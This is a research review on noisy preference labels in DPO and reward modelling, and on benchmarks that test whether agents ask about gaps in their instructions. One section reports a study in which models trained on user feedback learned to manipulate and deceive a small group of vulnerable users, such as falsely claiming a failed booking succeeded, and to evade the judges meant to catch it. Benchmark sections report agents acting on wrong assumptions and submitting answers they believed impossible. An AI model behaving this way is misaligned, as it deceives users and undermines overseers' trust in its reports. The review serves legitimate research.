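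Im and Li proved that ordinary training can maintain high accuracy even when nearly 50% of labels are randomly flipped, if there are enough labels, the model represents the two kinds of example differently enough, and training stops after a limited number of steps. When the representations are similar, the number of labels required grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% therefore multiplies the requirement by about nine.

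They checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two traits, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels in five-point steps. One trait was a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was a willingness to make "acausal trades", meaning bargains with agents one can't communicate with. The model's internal representations of the two sides were more than three times as far apart for the second trait, and the model stayed accurate up to a higher error rate. An instruction-tuned version separated the examples more and coped better with flipped labels, while a smaller Llama model did worse on both measures. A developer could measure this separation before training to judge whether ordinary DPO is likely to be safe. The theory covers clear-cut choices between two answers, so it may be less useful for long responses that differ in many ways.

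Qu and colleagues tested the corrections on two harder tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a conversation. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random, trained Llama-2-7B, and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's output with that of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The figures are win rates, so the remaining cases include ties as well as losses.

| Method | Summaries: 20% / 30% / 40% flipped | Conversation: 20% / 30% / 40% flipped |
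|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 14% / 11% / 11% | 19% / 14% / 13% |
| Average-preserving correction | 45% / 54% / 52% | 45% / 50% / 41% |
| Dr.DPO (distributionally robust) | 55% / 61% / 50% | 61% / 61% / 40% |
| Learned weights | 62% / 61% / 61% | 65% / 74% / 41% |

Label smoothing lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won in every test, while the other three methods won more often than they lost. Qu and colleagues' own method did best overall. It trains a small network to give each pair a weight. Without any clean labels, the network learns to choose weights that keep the language model's judgement the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back.

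The learned weights also show the approach's limit. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. For conversations with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could hardly distinguish correct labels from flipped ones. At that error rate, the approach's win rate was no better than that of the average-preserving correction.

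### When some labels are more likely to be wrong

Real raters make more mistakes on some items than on others. For example, they may err more often when responses are long, because comparing them takes more effort. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated errors that depend on the pair of responses. Their program calculated a flip probability from features such as response length, and flipped the label if it was above 0.8. FA-DPO had to estimate the flip probabilities while it trained the language model.

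With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped in this way, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better response 65.0% of the time after ordinary DPO, 64.0% after the average-preserving correction, and 78.9% after FA-DPO, which scored about the same with 20% flipped. The average-preserving correction had helped against Qu and colleagues' random flips, but it did not help here because its main assumption, that every label is equally likely to be wrong, was false.

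FA-DPO has to identify the wrong labels without any labels known to be correct. It can do so because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a partly trained model's predictions often differ from the flipped labels. Xu and colleagues use this early stage to train the estimator of flip probabilities before they start alternating between the two models. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this step and 77% to 85% without it.

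The result is promising, but the test favoured the method because FA-DPO estimated the flips from response lengths, and the simulated flips depended on the same family of features. Human errors might depend on something that FA-DPO doesn't measure, such as whether the rater knows the subject.

Accuracy at picking the better response also does not reliably predict how well a model will write. On HH_Golden, a dataset where the chosen and rejected responses are very different, flipping 10% of the labels reduced the accuracy of ordinary DPO only from 98.9% to 93.5%. But the trained model's win rate, meaning how often an AI judge preferred its responses to the untrained model's, fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 40% reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, but reduced the win rate only from 67.0% to 64.4%. Both experiments used Pythia-1B, a very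 small model.

### A small set of reliable labels

A developer who can't infer the errors from the data can pay for some better labels, for instance by having experts check a sample. Pan and colleagues designed CleanRM to use such a sample. They set aside 5% of each dataset as clean and corrupted the rest by flipping labels at rates that depended on the score another reward model gave each response.

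CleanRM first trains a network to estimate two error rates for each response: the chance that raters mark a good response as bad, and the chance that they mark a bad one as good. It adjusts these estimates until undoing the estimated flips makes the noisy labels resemble the clean labels on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a version of the average-preserving correction that uses each response's own error rates.

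The researchers measured success with R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
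| SelectiveRM, a filter that uses no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM, with separate error rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, estimating separate error rates improved the result more than using a single rate. The filter came fairly close to CleanRM without any clean labels, so the clean set adds a moderate benefit when errors look random. Better reward models also produced safer assistants. When the researchers used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its score on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, rose from 0.665 with no correction to 0.794 with CleanRM.

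A clean set can also reveal that most of the labels are wrong in the same way, an advantage this experiment doesn't measure. Every other method here finds errors by looking for labels that don't fit the rest. A clean set has this advantage only if its labels come from a better source of information. An expert who looks at the tidy folder on the same afternoon as the ordinary raters may make the same mistake.

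### The price of caution

Methods that allow for errors in feedback can do worse when the feedback contains few errors. Kim and colleagues found a large drop in performance for this reason in a public-health task based on data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. A language model was given an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" and had to write a formula that scored each mother's priority for a call.

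Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the outcomes of each pair of formulas ten times, which provided the uncertainty estimate that DPO-PRO needs. They trained Llama 3 8B on 9,500 pairs, and the AI judge then compared the outcomes of the trained model's formulas with those of formulas from the training data.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
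| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Without added errors, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of its comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won more often than ordinary DPO. In one example from the noisy condition, the request was to favour young and elderly people. Ordinary DPO also gave extra points for low income and low education, while DPO-PRO left out income but kept education. A narrower reading like this is safer if the wider one is based on faulty labels, but it can miss something that the health worker meant.

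However, the size of the loss is uncertain. DPO-PRO did much better with flipped labels than with clean ones, and it is hard to see why errors would help it that much. The results may vary considerably between training runs.

In a separate test on UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO's performance relative to ordinary DPO depended on how cautious it was set to be. With no labels flipped, a mild version beat the dataset's preferred response 32.6% of the time, according to a reward model, compared with 29.8% for ordinary DPO and 27.2% for the most cautious version. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead of every version of DPO-PRO. With 60% flipped, the most cautious version did best, at 24.1% compared with 21.8% for ordinary DPO. The developer has to choose the level of caution before training, and the Cleanlab figures are too ambiguous to show which level is best.

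### Learning from clicks, copies and skips

Many users never rate answers, but they copy some and skip others. A developer can collect these signals cheaply from ordinary use. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a user as copying an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that sort of answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore still have liked it.

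How often people copy answers they like also depends on the type of request. Suppose people like 80% of an assistant's factual answers and 80% of its friendly conversational replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational replies they like. They then copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all conversational replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as disliked will wrongly learn that factual answers are ten times as popular, and training the assistant with that reward model could make it respond to friendly conversation with lists of facts.

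Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates one probability that the user likes an answer and another that the user would act on liking it. It then works out how likely it is that an uncopied answer was liked anyway. In the example, that probability for friendly conversation is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79

so the method treats most of the uncopied conversation as a success. For factual answers, the probability is 0.67.

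Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets with explicit ratings, keeping only simulated records of which answers users copied. Compared with a reward model that treated uncopied answers as disliked, ImplicitRM raised R² from 0.554 to 0.787 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.118 to 0.311 on HelpSteer. The advantage was largest when users rarely copied answers they liked, and it shrank as copying became more common.

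Real data would be harder to interpret because the log records only whether the user copied the answer. A copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of people like the answer but few of them copy it, or that only 4% like it and all of them copy it. ImplicitRM has to tell these cases apart using patterns across many answers. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that its probability estimates are correct and that a copy always signals approval, although people may click by accident or copy a bad answer to show a colleague what went wrong.

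### Feedback that a model can learn to game

In all these experiments, the errors introduced by the researchers stay fixed during training. During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces new responses and keeps adjusting them to earn better feedback. If some users reward a harmful response, training can make that response more common. This risk also exists outside the laboratory, because some companies train on live users' reactions, as with Cursor's coding models and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

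In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models with feedback from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. Some of these users would give good ratings to responses that harmed or misled them, and the models reliably learned to exploit this. For example, a booking assistant could earn a good rating by telling the user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

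Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who inspected 100 random conversations would expect to see only two with vulnerable users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two remedies. One used another language model as a judge to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, and the other mixed in standard safety training. Both helped in some settings but failed in others, and they sometimes led the models to manipulate people in subtler ways. A judge removes only the manipulation it detects, so the remaining conversations can teach the model to manipulate people in ways the judge misses. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not reliably reveal the problem.

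The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small group of users, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how often real people would reward manipulation, because the researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and how they would respond.

Corrections for flipped labels don't solve this problem. Suppose that 90% of vulnerable users approve of a manipulative response and 60% approve of an honest one. If the developer assumes that 10% of ratings are flipped at random, the corrected approval rates are

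(0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.00 for the manipulative response

(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.625 for the honest one

The manipulative response still has the higher approval rate, and its lead has grown from 30 points to 37.5. Correcting for any single error rate below 50% widens the gap between two approval rates but never reverses their order. These users meant the ratings they gave, so there are no accidental flips to undo.

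The other methods have related weaknesses. A filter that removes inconsistent labels will keep those from vulnerable users, because these users agree with each other. Distributionally robust training becomes less cautious as raters agree more, so it offers the least protection when nearly all vulnerable users approve. A method that estimates separate error rates could in principle learn that approval from vulnerable users is unreliable, but it would need trustworthy labels for their conversations. A random clean set of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 of these.

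Those 20 might not help for long either. If the developer collects the clean set before training, it will contain few or no examples of the kinds of manipulation the model learns later. The developer would need to keep checking new conversations as the model changes, look specifically for people who are easily led to give high ratings, and judge the responses by what happened to those people afterwards.

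## Benchmarks: do agents notice that an instruction is incomplete?

Most benchmarks for agents set a complete task and check only the result. If a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asks. Suppose an agent is told to delete the "old reports" in a shared folder, which has two equally likely readings, and the benchmark uses pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. An agent that never asks and picks a reading at random each time would pass 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of such tasks. In actual use the agent gets only one attempt, and it would delete the wrong reports half the time.

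Several research groups have therefore built tests in which guessing rarely works. They take a task agents can already solve, then remove a fact the solution depends on or make it vague. The agent can ask questions of a simulated user, usually a language model, that has been given the fact. The researchers record whether the agent asks, makes an assumption or fails. Because agents could solve the original task, a much lower score on the altered version must come mainly from the missing or vague fact.

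The researchers choose the gaps in the instructions, so these tests can't show how often real instructions have gaps. As in the REVOIR experiments, the simulated user never gets tired of questions, and its answers are correct. In the earlier folder example, the value of asking fell from 8 to 1.2 when only 80% of the answers were right. Only trials with people can show how much of its score an agent would keep with a user who is busy, unsure or mistaken.

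### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is a test from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. It adapts 150 software repair tasks and 150 tasks in which the agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

- 42% are missing facts. One request asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define quick.
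- 36% are ambiguous. A request about "countries in the Middle East" could cover different lists of countries.
- 22% are contradictory. One question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given every missing fact. They rejected gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times.

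Many of the gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of the gaps.

A language model plays the user. It compares each question from the agent with the list of planted gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It also rejects broad questions and never fills more than one gap at a time. A cooperative person would give more information, so the test may understate how well some agents would do with one.

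The researchers score the questions as well as the results. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four each hit a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The score is

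2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145

or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, which would reward the agent for burying the user in questions. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

The table shows pass@3 with all the facts supplied and with the agent left to decide whether to ask, followed by recall and precision.

| Model | Task type | All facts supplied | Agent decides whether to ask | Gaps found | Questions that hit a gap |
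|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |

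Pass rates are much lower than the share of gaps found because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Database tasks have about four gaps each. If an agent finds each gap 62% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 15% of attempts (0.62⁴) and succeeds at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. This matches Claude's score, and the same calculation for Gemini gives its score of 34%. Scores can therefore rise steeply once an agent finds most of the gaps. For GPT-5.4-Pro, the calculation gives less than 1%, but its actual score was 17%, so it probably found most of its gaps in a few tasks.

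The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked few questions, averaging between one and two per task, and mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, the column did not exist in the database. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway.

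Elfeki and colleagues then tried to train the skill. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, the model also received the fraction of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a new hit is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a question is worth asking if its chance p of hitting a gap satisfies

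0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

which means p above about 15%. The researchers chose that threshold, and a busy person might want a much higher one.

After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and passed more of the 30 unseen tasks of that type. Its questions also improved on the other type of task, but by less. This suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. But annotators followed the same rules to create all the gaps, so the model may partly have learned what a planted gap looks like. Also, with 30 test tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

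### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since April. These come from the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 5 December 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.33 |

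The ranking doesn't label its score, but it is almost certainly pass@3 over both types of task. In the original study, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 5% of database tasks and 3% of software tasks. The average is 4%, close to its score of 4.33 in the ranking, while its Ask-F1 was far higher, at 19% and 36%. Most of the scores also correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 tasks for 79.67%.

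Commentary published with the ranking still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a pass@3 of 24%. That model now scores 38.33%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has risen from about 20% to 35.33%. Scale Labs does not explain why, so changes to the test may account for part of the apparent progress. Even so, the leader scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the current list. Since models almost never pass these tasks without asking questions, the newest ones must be noticing most of the gaps in their instructions.

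A score near 80 is less reassuring for someone who gets only one attempt. The leader passed about 80% of tasks within three attempts, so its success rate per attempt is somewhere between about 41%, if every task were equally hard, and 80%, if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. The ranked score also doesn't depend on how many questions the agent asked, so a model that asked too many questions could do as well as one that asked few.

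Programming ability probably isn't what limits the leading agents on HiL-Bench, which took its software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In an October 2026 index of its rankings, Scale Labs listed three agents that passed about 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of fully specified software tasks.

The instructions around a model also affect its score. On the leaderboard, every agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't work out. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in commercial coding tools. With default settings, pass@3 was only 7% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and 3% for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Some tools discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

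Trinh and colleagues then added a question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Telling Codex that it must ask or fail the task had the largest effect. Claude Code responded more to a rule against treating patterns in the existing code as an answer. A user therefore can't infer from a model's leaderboard rank how often a product built on it will ask.

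### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent may fail to notice a gap in its instructions, ask a poor question, or ignore the reply. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested for these failures separately. GPT-4o rewrote 500 detailed reports of software faults as short summaries. It also played the user, answering from the full report and indicating when the report did not contain the answer.

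To test whether agents notice that an instruction is incomplete, the researchers gave them either a full report or a summary, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a summary and how often it asked unnecessary questions about a full report.

| Model | Mild prompt: failed to ask | Mild prompt: asked needlessly | Strong prompt: failed to ask | Strong prompt: asked needlessly |
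|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, while DeepSeek asked less and Qwen never asked. A developer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to a prompt can't know which of these effects to expect without testing the model.

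The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. The test counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that explores the code for longer before asking would count as missing the gap. But a summary looks very different from a full report, so noticing should have been easier than it usually is. Real vague reports more often contained code snippets, error messages and half-finished sentences than the summaries did.

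When the prompt required the models to ask questions, they all fixed more bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full bug reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama. Qwen asked roughly six questions per task and Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they learned a similar amount. Sonnet 4 tended to search the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know.

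Qwen also sometimes failed to use the answers it received. It would ask which files needed changing, get the right answer, and then search for the files anyway. It repaired slightly fewer faults when it had asked for file locations than when it had not.

### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

An agent that asks about every gap in its instructions will waste people's time, because it could fill many of the gaps itself. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted gaps by what happened when agents tried to work without the missing information. The researchers used a language model to delete one or two facts from longer tasks in three existing benchmarks, had agents attempt each altered task several times, and selected 285 of the altered tasks.

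A gap counted as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably succeeded anyway. The table gives pass@3 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require various online tools, before and after the agent could question a simulated user.

| Gap | Variants in all three benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.5: before / after | GPT-5.2: before / after |
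|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 121 | 14% / 70% | 14% / 76% |
| Divergent | 94 | 73% / 77% | 53% / 63% |
| Benign | 70 | 90% / 100% | 95% / 85% |

Nearly all the benefit of asking came from the outcome-critical gaps. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since only 20 of the MCP-Atlas variants were benign. For some other models, the scores in the study's tables also differ by up to 10 points on the same condition.

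Whether a gap is critical also depends on the agent. On the software variants in the outcome-critical group, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. When the agents could ask questions, Sonnet did so in only 11% of its attempts at the software tasks, and its overall pass rate on them did not rise. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%.

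In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording lowered performance more than missing information did. Pass@3 was 29.6% when the researchers deleted a fact and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for "skyblue (#87CEEB)". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to notice when a fact is clearly missing, whereas a vague phrase can lead it to make a confident assumption. People who write "the usual format" may therefore get worse results than those who don't mention the format.

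Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was, then counted the questions it asked over 300 attempts. The gain is how much the average share of checkpoints the agent met per task increased compared with when it could not ask questions.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
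| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Sonnet asked most often about outcome-critical gaps when the user was waiting, and least often about benign gaps when the user was busy. This is roughly what decision theory recommends, although nobody gave Sonnet numerical payoffs.

The test deliberately excludes requests that still make sense and can be completed after a fact is deleted. For example, the researchers discarded a variant if the deletion turned "find all users aged 18 to 34" into "find all users". But people can also leave out an age range by accident, and an agent can't detect that omission from the wording. It could discover the error only from other evidence, or by showing the person what it is about to do.

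### Recognising a gap without mentioning it

When a model doesn't point out a gap in an instruction, it may have failed to detect the gap, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares these two explanations using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

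Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models nearly always did so without seeking clarification. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer.

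The contrast is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The other condition prompted models to answer, which discourages questions. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They do suggest that having the model check a request for ambiguity in a separate step before it starts work could sometimes help.

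Longer tasks give an agent more chances to notice that an instruction is incomplete, but the agent also wastes more work if it doesn't notice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They began with two weeks of real conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents. The researchers reworded their questions when the answers disappointed them, and 176 of the 203 reworded questions contained information missing from the first version. The added information was most often the question's scope, such as a period or population, or the right technical term.

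The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and scored each agent's report against what the original question required. Removing all these details lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark, but the citations generally supported the reports' claims about as well as before. When the researchers cut "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about treating bleeding with a particular drug, one agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and a reader who checked its sources might find nothing wrong.

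Some loss was inevitable, since no agent could know which details the researchers had removed. A good agent would have asked, or at least stated its assumptions. The table gives the results on ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, with all the details removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
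| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Reports that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than reports that didn't mention a gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the gap mainly when the request is especially unclear, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. Their scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, since a person who reads "assuming you mean lung bleeding" can correct the agent at once.

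### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply the missing details later without being asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and maths problems, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once.

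When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. When the pieces came in separate messages, the models' best results fell only slightly, but their results became much less consistent. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user supplied the real details. Starting a new conversation with all the details in one message avoids much of this problem.

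In the folder example, someone might say "clear out the old reports", then "just the ones from before the audit", then "and archive them". An agent that deletes files after the first message, instead of waiting or asking, can't use the other two. Acting too early does more damage here than in the experiment, where a model could always rewrite its answer.

Later models are probably better at this. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of earlier parts of a conversation, no leading model reached 50% in early 2025, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.95 in the October 2026 index from Scale Labs. But the test does not split one instruction across several turns, so a model could do well on it and still start work before the person has finished explaining.

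## Experiments on when a question helps and how asking is trained

An agent that starts work with a detail missing may still recover if it gets the detail in time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026 by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measures how the value of receiving a missing detail changes as the work goes on.

### How long a missing fact stays useful

The researchers took 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had built and ran each one under seven conditions. In one, the agent received the complete instruction. In another, it received the incomplete instruction and no help. In the other five, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. The researchers calculated these percentages from the number of actions the same model had needed with the complete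 instruction. They tested three or four models per benchmark and made three attempts per condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The agents could not ask questions, so the results show how much each fact helped, whether or not an agent would have noticed that it was missing.

The researchers expected a fact to lose value as the agent committed itself:

value now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

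C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If knowing which reports count as old is worth 10 at the start, and four of the agent's first ten actions depended on it, then learning it after those ten actions is worth at most 6. The value of learning a missing goal should fall quickly because the goal affects almost every action. A missing file location affects only the steps that use the file, and the agent may find the file by itself.

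The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. An agent that has moved the wrong reports can move them back, so the fact may keep nearly all its value. The formula also counts every action equally. If one of the ten actions permanently deleted the wrong reports, the formula would still give the fact up to 90% of its value, even though the fact might by then be useless.

The table gives pass@3 on two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has software repairs.

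| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
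| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as giving a complete instruction, but by 70% it no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% meant after the first or second action. The researchers conclude that facts about inputs, such as where to find the data, stay useful until about the halfway point. The evidence for this on MCP-Atlas is weak. The success rate of 0.36 at 50% comes from 10 successes among 28 combinations of task and model, about one more than the agents would have managed without the fact. The goal figures come from only 18 combinations.

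The researchers also write in their abstract that clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their software results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied 90% of the way through a task still brought about two thirds of the benefit of a complete instruction, and late facts about inputs and constraints also helped. Late clarification probably helped because an agent can rewrite code. However, some of these tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at once, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. The third benchmark, a simulated company, showed no clear pattern because agents mostly failed even with complete instructions.

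In a separate set of 300 sessions at the simulated company, three models could decide whether to ask questions. Their prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. By that point on MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal had lost most of its value. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, although Claude asked less often. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones find far more of the gaps on HiL-Bench.

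### Looking before asking

An agent should settle the goal early, but it can't ask about a gap it hasn't found. On HiL-Bench, many gaps became visible only after agents had explored the database. Since reading files changes nothing, an agent can explore first and still ask before it makes any changes.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent can inspect the client's files and question a simulated client, but has to finish asking before it writes any code. The original conversations between clients and freelancers suggest that early questions can uncover much of what a first request leaves out. When clients revealed requirements that were missing from their first request, on average 69.2% of these came out in the first quarter of the conversation, although the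 records don't show when the freelancers began work.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine recent models tested. It scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but its software passed all the acceptance tests on only 67 of the 100 projects. The client was unusually dependable, because another model checked each of the client's replies for accuracy before the agent saw it.

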